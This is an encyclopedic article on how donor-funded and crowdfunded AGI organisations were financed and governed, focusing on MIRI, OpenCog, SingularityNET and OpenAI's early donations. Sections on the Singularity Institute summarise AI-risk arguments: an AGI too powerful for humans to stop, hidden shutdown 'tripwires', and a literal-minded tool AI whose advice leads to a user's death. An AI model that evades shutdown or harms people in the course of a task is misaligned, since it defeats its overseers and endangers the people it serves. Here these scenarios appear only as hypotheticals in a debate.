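# Donor-funded and crowdfunded organisations pursuing artificial general intelligence: financing, governance and track record

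## What counts as a donor-funded or crowdfunded AGI organisation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to reason and act across a wide range of domains, at about the human level or above. Most projects to build it have been run by companies and university laboratories, which are funded by investors, customers and public money. Since 2000 a handful of organisations have instead relied on gifts from private donors, small sums from enthusiasts who bought tokens or shares, unpaid programming, and free computing time. The best known are the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), OpenCog, SingularityNET, and OpenAI in its first years.

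An organisation is donor-funded if it pays for most of its work with gifts or grants that give the donor no right to profit. It is crowdfunded if it relies on many small contributors, who may give money or buy tokens or shares. Applying these definitions takes care because the organisations disagree about what AGI is, and several have changed their aim or their source of money.

### What the organisations mean by AGI

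In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this definition, a system must do paid jobs with little supervision. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a different wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work or autonomy. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but doesn't define AGI.

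*A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead requires an AGI to match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and proposes measuring this with the kinds of tests psychologists use on people.

Ben Goertzel, the researcher behind both OpenCog and SingularityNET, defined general intelligence without reference to humans. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) quotes his 2012 definition, the "ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments". *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes the current version of OpenCog's software, accordingly treats human-level intelligence as a somewhat arbitrary stage in a longer progression. People who wrote code for OpenCog were therefore contributing to a project with no obvious end point, whereas donors to OpenAI in 2018 were funding one that had an end point, at least on paper.

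People who share a definition can also disagree about whether a machine meets it. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, announced that the age of AGI had begun, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said much the same. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and an early user of the term AGI, rejected this, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the *Financial Times*. DeepMind uses a different definition, reserving the term for a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, but Legg also doubted that Astra met OpenAI's own standard.

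Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, give one reason such a dispute is hard to settle. They sort definitions by whether the machine must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count (anything at all, anything humans can do, or only what matters to humans). OpenAI's definition requires performance on most valuable work, and they object that a tester would have to check it against an ever-growing list of jobs. They also make a larger claim, that human intelligence is not general either and the field should find another goal. That claim rests on a very strict reading of "general", and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk have both disputed it. The objection about testing holds without the larger claim, and donors who fund AGI have no agreed way to find out whether their money produced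 it.

A less charitable reading is that the vagueness helps the people raising the money. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that AGI spread as a "marketing and fundraising banner" before anyone gave it testable content, and that the big laboratories fit their definitions to their own plans. The article gives little evidence for the point about the laboratories. It examines one claim in detail, that today's systems already are AGI because they beat an educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that the claim holds if AGI is defined by task performance, but fails if AGI is defined by a full psychological profile or the efficiency of learning new skills. On an economic definition, the claim stays undecided until there is evidence of machines replacing labour.

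A loose definition causes fewer problems than a tight one when sorting organisations. A group counts if it set out to build a broadly capable machine itself and raised its money for that purpose.

### What the payer gets in return

A **gift** is money given without any right to get it back or to share in whatever it produces. A foundation grant is a gift with a stated purpose, and often with a duty to report on the spending. Givers may still get other benefits, such as gratitude, access, a tax deduction or some informal influence. A pledge is a promise to give later.

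A **share** is a claim on part of a company's profit, usually with a vote attached. In 2019, OpenAI sold investors a capped right to profit. *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* reports that an investor could receive at most 100 times the money put in, and that the 2025 restructuring removed this limit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the cap among the features meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The cap may have done that, but it did not turn investors into donors, because somebody who puts in $1 million and may take out $100 million has bought a share.

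A **token** is a tradable digital unit on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Depending on its design, the buyer may be able to spend it on services on the issuer's network or use it to vote on how the project spends its funds, and can normally resell it. It usually carries no claim on the issuer's profits or assets. This makes token buyers hard to classify. Some may want to help build AGI and expect no money back, while others may be betting on the price and have no interest in AGI, and their purchases look identical on the ledger. Token sales therefore count as crowdfunding, which means only that many people paid, and not as gifts.

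**Volunteer work and donated computing** reduce what the organisation has to spend. A volunteer programmer may gain experience, a reputation or a name on a paper. If the project publishes its code under an open licence, anyone can use it, including competitors. In donated computing, a company or university gives the project free use of computers. This matters more for AI than for most volunteer software, since training a large model takes far more computing than a group of hobbyists could afford.

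### Nonprofits and tax exemption

Most gifts for AGI have gone to nonprofits, which are organisations without owners. A nonprofit can charge for services, pay competitive salaries, finish the year with a surplus and even own a profitable business. But it must keep any surplus and use it for its purpose, and no founder, director or donor may take a share. Lawyers call this "no distribution of profits".

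The rule gives donors some assurance that their money will not be paid out as dividends. It also prevents the organisation from raising large sums in the usual way, by selling shares in itself, because it has no owners.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of OpenAI, shows how much wealth a nonprofit can hold under this rule. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the *New York Times* on a tax filing, reports that the Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion. Of that, $140.2 billion was equity in the for-profit company and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. The Foundation gave away about $41 million during the year. Its directors can debate how to use the assets but cannot pay them out to themselves.

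In the United States, founders form a nonprofit under state law, and the Internal Revenue Service decides separately whether it qualifies for tax exemption as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. If it does, it pays no federal income tax on money it earns by pursuing its purpose, and its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. A donor who pays tax at 35% and deducts all of a $100,000 gift saves $35,000, so other taxpayers in effect cover about a third of the gift.

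In exchange, the state requires the organisation to pursue a charitable purpose, which can be scientific or educational. Insiders may receive reasonable pay but no other private benefit. The organisation may not campaign for political candidates and may lobby only to a limited extent. It must file a public yearly return, the Form 990, and if it closes, its remaining assets must go to another charitable use. To qualify as a public charity, it must also show broad support, typically by drawing at least a third of its income from the public, government bodies or other public charities. A very large gift from one person counts only partly towards that third, so failing the test is a real risk for an AGI nonprofit with two or three rich backers. A nonprofit that fails normally becomes a private foundation, with tighter rules on its spending and its dealings with insiders.

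An organisation can be donor-funded without any of this paperwork. A group of a few dozen volunteers with a chat server and borrowed computers has no legal form, but it still depends on gifts.

### Hard cases

GoodAI, in Prague, does not count as donor-funded because its founder invested in it rather than donating to it. Marek Rosa, whose studio makes the video game *Space Engineers*, founded the company in 2014 with $10 million of his own money and no venture capital. Its stated long-term goal is general AI that will automate thinking work in science, technology and business. In *Space Engineers dev launches AI spinoff*, Rosa told GamesIndustry.biz that he ran both the research and the business side. If he had given the same sum to a nonprofit, with no right to the proceeds, it would have counted even with a single donor. GoodAI has also been a donor itself, pledging $5 million in prizes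 for outside AGI researchers in 2017 and $300,000 in grants in 2020.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, does not count as donor-funded or crowdfunded because its money comes from investors. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that it was moving towards selling shares on the stock market. Some of its early investors may have cared more about safe AI than about returns. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given large sums to AI safety charities, led the first investment round, but he received shares in return. It makes sense to classify organisations by their funders' rights because these are written down, whereas motives are hard to observe.

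LawZero raises the opposite problem, because it is clearly donor-funded but may not be pursuing AGI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched it as a nonprofit in Montréal in June 2025, with about $30 million from philanthropists. It wants to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that would understand the world and make predictions about it without having goals or taking actions. One intended use is to guard other AI systems by blocking an action when the predicted risk of harm is too high. Whether Scientist AI would count as AGI depends on the definition. OpenAI's Charter requires high autonomy, which Scientist AI is designed not to have. DeepMind's definition is based on the brain's cognitive abilities, and a very good Scientist AI might come close to meeting it. The definition at the start of this section requires AGI to act as well as reason, so LawZero falls just outside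 it. LawZero is still useful for comparison because it has to pay for the same kinds of researchers and computers, and it expects computing to take the vast majority of its spending.

OpenAI was donor-funded from 2015 to 2019 and has been mainly investor-funded since. It began as a nonprofit supported by gifts, including Musk's. Its 2018 Charter warned that the mission would need "substantial resources", and in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. OpenAI's *Our structure* stresses that the nonprofit has always controlled the for-profit, and EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), likewise describes the Foundation as still in control after 2025, though O'Brien qualifies this control with the word "technically". Whatever the extent of that control, it is a separate matter from who funds the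 company. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, so nearly three quarters of any gain belongs to holders other than the charity.

MIRI has relied on donations throughout, but its aim has changed. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, meant it to speed up the arrival of AI, but he came to fear that AI would be dangerous, and by 2005 the institute had turned to the risks. Today it campaigns for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. There is no clear date at which it stopped being an AGI builder, because for years it still hoped to work out how to design a safe AGI. There is little doubt that it counts as a donor-funded AGI organisation in its early period. Its later decades are much better evidence of what donors will support than of whether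 donations can build AGI.

### The main organisations

- 2000: the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). Yudkowsky founded it as a US nonprofit with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins; it took the name MIRI in 2013.
- 2008: OpenCog. Goertzel and collaborators released the code of a system that combines several AI methods and that they hoped would grow into AGI; volunteers, grants and contract work have kept it going.
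- 2015: OpenAI. Altman, Musk, Brockman and others announced a nonprofit laboratory in December of that year, with pledges from wealthy backers.
- 2017: SingularityNET. Goertzel and partners sold tokens to pay for an online marketplace where AI programs could trade services, and the project later became the main home of OpenCog's development.
- 2020: EleutherAI. Volunteers who met on the chat platform Discord set out to make open equivalents of OpenAI's language models, using donated computing. It is the loosest fit of the five, since its declared goal was open models and not AGI as such, but no other group shows as well how far unpaid work can go with the methods that the leading AGI companies use.

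## Why people give money to build AGI, and the objections

Donors have no claim on the profits a working AGI might earn. The organisations have offered four main reasons for giving anyway. OpenAI's founders argued that the need for profit would distort the work. Ben Goertzel argued that companies and grant agencies wouldn't pay for it. The Singularity Institute wanted a careful group to build AGI first. SingularityNET wanted a crowd, rather than a few large companies, to own the result.

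### Profit distorts the work

OpenAI's founders explained their choice of a nonprofit in the launch statement of December 2015. The reasoning in OpenAI (2015) comes down to four claims:

1. Human-level AI could do society enormous good, or enormous damage if people build or use it badly.
2. A laboratory that owes investors a return will sometimes put the return ahead of the good outcome.
3. A nonprofit has no shareholders to satisfy, so it can put the good outcome first.
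4. A nonprofit can nevertheless become a leading laboratory.

The founders wrote only that being "free from financial obligations" would help them focus on doing good. They didn't argue for the claim about investors or give an example of profit spoiling AI research.

Contract failure, the best-known theory of why people trust nonprofits, gives these donors some support. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed it in 1980. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) illustrates it with hospitals. A patient in an emergency can't shop around and may never know whether the treatment was any good, so an owner who keeps the profit could cut corners unnoticed. The managers of a nonprofit hospital can't pay the savings out to themselves, so they have less reason to do this, and the patient has some reason to prefer a nonprofit. A donor is even less able than the patient to judge the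 result, because somebody else usually receives what the donor pays for. Hansmann (1981) stressed that contract failure is much weaker for nonprofits that sell services than for those that rely on donations.

This theory fits AGI donors well. A person who gave to OpenAI in 2016 could hardly judge whether the research was good or the researchers careful. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, objected that Hansmann had conflated donors with customers, and that the theory works at most for donors. That objection doesn't apply to AGI gifts, because they come from donors.

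Contract failure is about protecting whoever pays, but an AGI would also affect people who never paid or agreed to anything, some of whom might lose their jobs to it or die in an accident. An honest nonprofit could give a donor who cares mostly about speed exactly what he wanted and still leave the rest of the world worse off. A ban on paying out profits stops managers from taking the donor's money, but it doesn't make them careful. To conclude that an organisation without shareholders would be good for humanity, OpenAI's founders also had to assume that researchers without investors would use their freedom to benefit the public, when they might use it to become famous or to be first.

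Some legal scholars doubt that the nonprofit form protects even the donor. According to *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), a manager who can't take home extra income can still do poor work because it takes less effort than good work. Bad providers can also register as nonprofits as easily as good ones, so the form isn't a reliable signal. *Agents Without Principals*, a law review article, adds that managers without pressure from shareholders may waste money or spend it on things the donor would have refused to fund. It also points out that the ban on distributing profits can't help anyone choose between two nonprofits. In 2016, for example, the ban applied to both OpenAI and MIRI.

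Hwang and Lund think contract failure can't be the full explanation, since foundations also control Carlsberg and IKEA, whose customers can judge the beer and furniture for themselves. They suggest that a purpose people believe in partly replaces supervision by shareholders, because it directs managers and motivates staff. OpenAI's founders seem to have counted on this, since they wrote that they hoped the right goal and structure would matter most to the best people in the field. Purpose may well help a laboratory recruit, but a motivated team can still build something dangerous.

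The original plan failed because of cost. In 2015 the backers committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. By 2019 OpenAI said that it would need billions for computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure suited it. It created a capped-profit company, and in doing so gave up part of its original argument. If owing investors a return tempts a laboratory to put money first, a cap of 100 times the investment leaves nearly all of that temptation in place. The argument then depends on whether the nonprofit can overrule the investors in practice.

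### Companies and grant agencies won't pay

Goertzel makes the case for private donors in *Goertzel vs Epstein*, a post about the money he took from the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He argues that AGI is possible and worth pursuing, but that governments and companies mostly pay for conventional research and until recently regarded AGI as an obscure corner of science. He says researchers therefore have to find rich individuals who will take an interest. Goertzel reports asking hundreds of possible funders over several decades, and adds that even Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, couldn't fund all his research through grants and corporate partnerships.

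This is one man's testimony, written to explain an embarrassing connection, so he had reason to stress how few options he had. His list of Epstein's gifts also shows that public funding was available for OpenCog if private donors contributed too. Three of the gifts, for $20,000, $45,000 and $35,000, supplied the private money that a Hong Kong government scheme required before it would support applications of OpenCog.

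A sceptic could also say that the funders looked at the proposals and judged them poor. Many projects go unfunded because they wouldn't work. Goertzel can reply that investors now put large sums into AGI, so the people who dismissed the subject were wrong. That vindicates the subject but not his own design, because most of the money went to companies training large neural networks.

AGI was also becoming less neglected by 2012. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) mentions that Demis Hassabis had already raised several million dollars of venture capital and that Google had a head of AGI research. To justify giving on grounds of neglect today, a donor would need to point to something narrower that investors still ignore, such as an unfashionable design or safety work that won't lead to a product.

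After a few hundred rejections, a researcher who relies on rich individuals is poorly placed to be selective about donors. Goertzel blames constant fundraising for his failure to look into Epstein, who gave his projects about $360,000. He says roughly $100,000 of that came after Epstein's 2008 sentence, but the gifts he dates to 2009 or later total about $260,000. He says he regrets taking any of the money.

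### A careful group should get there first

The Singularity Institute's early argument was more ambitious. Around 2001 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit interested in nanotechnology, published Eliezer Yudkowsky's announcement that the Singularity Institute had become a charity and that gifts to it were now tax-deductible. He wrote that its long-term purpose was to build the "seed AI", designed to understand and improve itself, that would become the first AI beyond human level. The institute also meant to persuade other AI projects to adopt "Friendly AI", its name for AI with benevolent goals.

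The clearest short account of the reasoning comes from a critic, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Within the next 20 to 100 years, somebody may build an AGI vastly more intelligent than people.
2. It will probably have a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, and will act to get the highest score.
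3. It will be too powerful for humans to stop.
4. Most possible goals would be disastrous for us, so a builder who doesn't take great care will probably produce a disaster.
5. Somebody therefore has to work out how to give the first AGI a goal that suits humans, and then either build it or teach the people who will.

In a discussion that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, who supported the institute, gave "tripwires" as an example of what he hoped to see. These hidden mechanisms would shut down an AGI if it began to behave unexpectedly. He conceded that it was hard to value such tools so long before AGI existed.

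### GiveWell's doubts in 2010

GiveWell's readers kept asking about the institute. Karnofsky wrote in *Singularity Summit*, a 2010 GiveWell blog post, that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion, but that the institute wasn't a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

A reader asked whether even a small reduction in the risk of human extinction would outweigh anything a charity could do for people alive today. Karnofsky agreed with the literal claim, but he did not believe that any project he had seen reduced the risk meaningfully. He also thought that projects with visible results in the short or medium term were easier to hold to account. He compared the argument to Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an astronomical payoff without evidence, and the size of the payoff seems to oblige you to hand over your wallet.

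The philosopher Nick Beckstead answered in the comments with the example of voting. One vote in a swing state has perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and voting can still be sensible. If some effort had the same chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the expected reduction would be one in a billion, or about seven lives counting only the seven billion people then alive. Karnofsky replied that he did not object to small probabilities. He would pay to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but he had no figure he could trust for the institute's chances of success.

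I think Karnofsky had the stronger argument, because Beckstead's calculation starts from the number in dispute. Beckstead also made the good point that one can be confident a probability exceeds some low threshold without knowing what it is, but this helps only a donor who already has some evidence that the organisation can do the work.

### Karnofsky's 2012 critique and the replies

Two years later Karnofsky went further, arguing that the institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it had would make a catastrophe more likely.

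He asked readers to suppose that the institute had built an AGI with a seemingly airtight proof that its goals were Friendly, checked by a hundred of the best-qualified people in the world. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because everything would depend on a theory the builders had never tested. He thought a "tool", which works out the best action and shows it to the user as Google Maps shows a route, would be much safer than an "agent", which carries out the action itself. He argued that nearly all software could run as a tool, yet the institute assumed an AGI would be an agent. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the idea of Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant, because other technology would have changed the problem by then.

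Yudkowsky replied that a safe tool would need the same specialists as a safe agent, because somebody has to turn "show the user a good plan" into mathematics. He borrowed an example in which a user asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool truthfully reports that the user will soon die of it, the user commits suicide in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. Users also can't check advice they don't understand, such as a DNA sequence that supposedly codes for a cure for cancer. A lot of software already acts without human approval, for instance in car engines and stock trading.

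In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012), then the institute's director, argued that even if several careful teams built only tools, a later team could still build an agent. He also argued that nobody could enforce a worldwide ban, because AI research needs only "a few computers". That argument against a ban is much weaker now, because training a leading model takes an enormous data centre. The institute, now called MIRI, campaigns for an international halt.

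Both sides were partly right about tools and agents. The first widely used chatbots mostly answered questions, much as Karnofsky expected. Companies then turned the same models into agents because customers wanted work done, not just described. His scenario of a builder relying on a proof to launch a finished, untested AGI seems further from what happened. Companies have released a long series of weaker systems and learned from their failures, which supports his faith in feedback more than the institute's plan.

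Karnofsky had separate doubts about the organisation itself. He found few impressive endorsements or achievements that an outsider would recognise. The staff seemed to spend more time on blog posts and "rationality training" than on AI. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the institute, 22% of that year's budget. He advised donors who cared about extinction risks to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity from which they could recommend grants later, and wait for a better option.

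The institute conceded much of this. Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, told Karnofsky that the complaints about past competence were generally correct. He defended the outreach by saying that a research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year, and that the institute first had to find the donors and the mathematicians. The institute's leaders said they had reported the theft knowing that it would put donors off. No outside accountant had audited the books, and Muehlhauser was hiring a bookkeeper to make an audit possible, which itself required donations. A cautious donor would therefore wait for better controls, while the institute needed donations to introduce them. Any small charity can face this problem, but it doesn't give a particular donor a reason to donate before the controls are in place.

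### Would one more builder speed up the race?

Karnofsky had also heard the argument that people would choose to build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that a team in that much of a hurry wouldn't use the institute's theory, because doing so would slow the team down. Speed is also a problem for a careful team, because care takes time and the plan requires that team to finish first. It would need a big lead or much better ideas, or it would have to be less careful.

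A new team may also make the others hurry, which could easily cancel the benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 30% if an existing team wins and 10% if a careful newcomer wins, but the newcomer has only a 5% chance of winning. If nobody else reacts, the newcomer lowers the overall risk from 30% to 29%. If the others rush and their risk rises to 32%, the overall risk becomes 30.9%, which is higher than if donors had not funded the newcomer. With these figures, the benefit disappears once the rivals' risk rises by just over one percentage point.

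The usual reply is that staying out doesn't stop anyone else, and leaves the least careful teams to set the pace. That may be right, particularly if a careful team at the front can influence how others behave or what governments require. But each new group can use the same argument to justify joining, with no obvious point at which it stops applying. OpenAI's founders wanted a leading laboratory that would put everyone's interests first. Six years later, as Hwang and Lund recount, former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety founded Anthropic. Each group could make a reasonable case for itself, but the second added another competitor.

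### The crowd should pay and govern

Goertzel also sought funding from the public. In its white paper, SingularityNET (2019) said that the benefits of AI shouldn't go only to "a small set of powerful institutions". Its marketplace was meant to reward participants who did something useful. According to Built on Cardano's *SingularityNET*, a summary in a directory of blockchain projects, the white paper described the network as a kind of cooperative in which token holders would make most major decisions and a foundation would provide guidance and handle daily management.

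The argument holds only if whoever owns the most capable AI can keep most of the benefit, selling tokens spreads ownership widely, and token holders vote for the common good. The network must also produce AI good enough to compete. One optimistic prediction on this last point, from a paper abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, is that a shared market would help separate AI programs work together and develop into true AGI.

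The weakness is in the voting. If each token carries a vote, a buyer with a thousand times as much money can buy a thousand times as many votes, and people who buy no tokens get none. Limiting each person's votes is hard on a blockchain, where one person can open many accounts. OpenAI's worry about investors also applies to any buyers who hope to profit from the token's price. The foundation could intervene to protect the wider public, but then it would be governing instead of the crowd.

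In *The crusade against the oligopolies*, Goertzel calls the struggle with the big technology companies an uphill battle because of their "massive head start". He takes heart from Linux, the operating system that volunteers and companies develop together and anyone may use. Linux is a fair example of open software beating expectations, but it is a weaker guide to safety because a faulty operating system was never likely to threaten everyone.

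That worry applies to openness generally, because careless and malicious people can also use a published method, and nobody can take it back. OpenAI's founders promised to encourage publication and share any patents with the world in the same statement that warned of the damage AI could do. They had apparently seen the problem, since they wanted AI spread as widely "as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both quoted that wording. OpenAI's current version of the page reads only "as possible".

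Defenders of openness reply that secrecy is also dangerous, because it concentrates power and keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. One compromise is to publish safety methods and withhold whatever makes the systems more capable, but the two often overlap. More fundamentally, donors want incompatible things. The Singularity Institute wanted a careful builder to stay in control of the first AGI, while SingularityNET wanted no single group in control.

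### Premises that evidence can test

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much weight to give future generations, whether everyone deserves a share in AI's benefits, and whether a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe is worth a donation. Financial accounts can't settle these questions. The following premises are factual claims, though the one about rivals is hard to test because nobody can see how the same race would have gone without the extra team.

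| Premise | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Gifts can pay for a leading laboratory | Donor-funded laboratories fall behind or turn to investors |
| A nonprofit will put its purpose ahead of money | Its directors give way when investors or staff want something else |
| Companies and grant agencies won't fund AGI | They pay for the same kind of research on a large scale |
| A careful builder can get there first | Careful teams trail, or drop precautions to keep up |
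| Another careful builder won't make its rivals rush | Rivals shorten their testing or bring releases forward in response |
| Token holders will govern for the common good | Few of them vote, or a handful of large holders decide |
| Open publication does more good than harm | People do serious damage with published methods or models |

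## Gifts, pledges and grants from private donors

The claim that gifts can pay for a leading laboratory is the easiest premise in the table above to check against figures. Public copies of Form 990 usually omit donors' names, but OpenAI's and MIRI's returns and documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show how much the two organisations received, when, and on what terms.

### Promises, payments and conditions

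A pledge can be worth much less than its face value, because the donor may pay late, pay only part of it or withdraw it. Charities seldom sue over a broken pledge, and a loosely worded one may not be enforceable. Accountants nevertheless count an unconditional pledge as income when the donor makes it. OpenAI's *Schedule O*, an attachment to its 2018 tax return, describes a $20 million pledge that a donor made in 2017 and paid in 2018. OpenAI counted it in 2017 in its financial statements and in 2018 on its tax return. This created a $20 million difference between the two in each year, though neither was misreported.

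Donors can also restrict a gift to a stated purpose, whereas an unrestricted gift can pay for anything within the charity's mission. In one Californian case, a donor endowed a professorship of heart and chest surgery at UCLA and required the money to move to another medical school if UCLA didn't meet the terms. Large grants to AGI projects have often had far fewer conditions. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), for example, announced $30 million for the laboratory's general use, in three yearly payments of $10 million. Paying in instalments gives a donor some influence even without a formal restriction, because the charity has to worry about the next payment.

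OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption listed a $10 million loan from Sam Altman among its assets, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. A loan helps a new charity pay its staff, but it doesn't count as a donation because the charity has to repay it.

### OpenAI's $1 billion

OpenAI's launch statement in December 2015 named nine backers, including Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon, and put their combined commitment at $1 billion. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. During its dispute with Musk, OpenAI (2024) published an email in which he asked for "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless". He proposed announcing $1 billion and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." The $1 billion figure therefore seems to have depended largely on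 Musk's offer.

In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, the OpenAI charity reported gifts of $133.2 million over the five years from 2016, only about 13% of the announced sum. It received about $5 million more over the next four years. *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in* (2023), a TechCrunch investigation, found that one of the nine backers, the nonprofit YC Research, never gave anything.

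OpenAI's description of the pledge has changed. In 2015 it attributed the $1 billion to all the funders together, but in its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) alleged that he had himself "pledged $1 billion in donations". The email only partly supports this, since Musk offered to cover whatever the others did not provide.

The shortfall also does not prove that the donors broke their promises. The launch statement set no deadline, and a donor who had planned to give $50 million over a decade had much less reason to continue once investors were funding the organisation.

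About $90 million or more came from donors other than Musk. In February 2018 OpenAI announced new donors, including Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and Gabe Newell, who runs the video game company Valve. It also said Hoffman was giving significantly more. Newell gave $20 million, according to PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018*, which drew on emails released in the lawsuit.

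### How Musk gave $38 million

Musk has given several figures for his donations to OpenAI. In 2023 he wrote on X that he had donated $100 million. He then told CNBC that it was about $50 million, according to The Tribune's *Musk never donated $100 mn to ChatGPT developer OpenAI*. TechCrunch could trace only about $15 million to him in public filings. In April 2026 he testified that he had given $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He added that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, and that OpenAI wouldn't exist without him.

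The judge's summary of undisputed facts, in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, also puts Musk's total at about $38 million. Of this, $12.7 million paid the rent on OpenAI's office from September 2016 to September 2020. The rest came at $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, which implies about five payments. Musk supplied roughly 29% of the gifts OpenAI received between 2016 and 2020.

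All of Musk's cash gifts reached OpenAI through intermediaries. He first gave to YC.org, OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts tax-deductible gifts for a project awaiting its own tax exemption and passes the money on. Once OpenAI had its exemption, Musk used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. He got his tax deduction when he paid into a fund, and the fund's sponsor owned the money from then on. However, neither side in the lawsuit identified a case in which an intermediary failed to pass his money on as directed.

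This route helps explain why reporters found so little of Musk's money, since a sponsor's grant doesn't publicly identify the person who recommended it. It also gave OpenAI a legal argument. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had made no cash donations to it at all, because he had given up ownership before the money arrived. (The court later dismissed his lawsuit because he had filed it too late.)

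Paying in instalments also gave Musk influence over OpenAI. In September 2017, during an argument about who would control a possible for-profit company, he emailed the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they firmly committed to staying a nonprofit. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". They assured him that they still favoured the nonprofit, but he left the board in February 2018 and afterwards paid only for the office, just under $10 million in all.

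### Why gifts fell behind costs

ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects the nonprofit's tax returns. Their spending figures reflect the cost of running the laboratory only up to 2018, because OpenAI then moved its staff into the new for-profit company.

| Year | Gifts received | Nonprofit's spending |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million |
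| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $13.0 million |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $1.4 million |
| 2022 | $1,611 | $1.3 million |
| 2023 | $5.0 million | $2.9 million |
| 2024 | $4,433 | $7.8 million |

Gifts to OpenAI grew at first, by a factor of 3.6 between 2016 and 2018, but its spending grew by a factor of 4.6. Most of the increase in spending came from costs other than salaries, including computing, rent and staff benefits, which rose from $4.6 million in 2016 to $38.4 million in 2018. Salaries came to $14.6 million in 2017, when OpenAI paid its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, about $750,000, and fell slightly in 2018.

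At the end of 2017 the charity had only enough net assets to cover about three months of spending at that year's rate. When Musk withheld his payments, Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. Altman testified that OpenAI was operating "on a shoestring", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, The Verge's trial coverage. OpenAI had hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 but got just under $50 million. That total included the $20 million pledge left over from 2017, so other gifts came to about $30 million.

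Meanwhile the founders' estimates of what they needed had grown far beyond what donors were giving. OpenAI dates the change to early 2017, when its researchers were training a system to play the video game Dota and found they needed much more computing than expected. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI has published, Sutskever wrote that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially each year, but that AGI might be possible with less than $10 billion of hardware. At the rate of OpenAI's best year for donations, raising $10 billion would take 200 years. By December 2018 Musk was telling the other founders that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that they needed "billions per year immediately".

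Nobody involved seems to have believed that donations would be enough. OpenAI chose which emails to publish and had an interest in showing that a for-profit company was unavoidable, but the judge listed the founders' worry about capital among the undisputed facts. Musk's proposed solution, attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow", relied on commercial income too.

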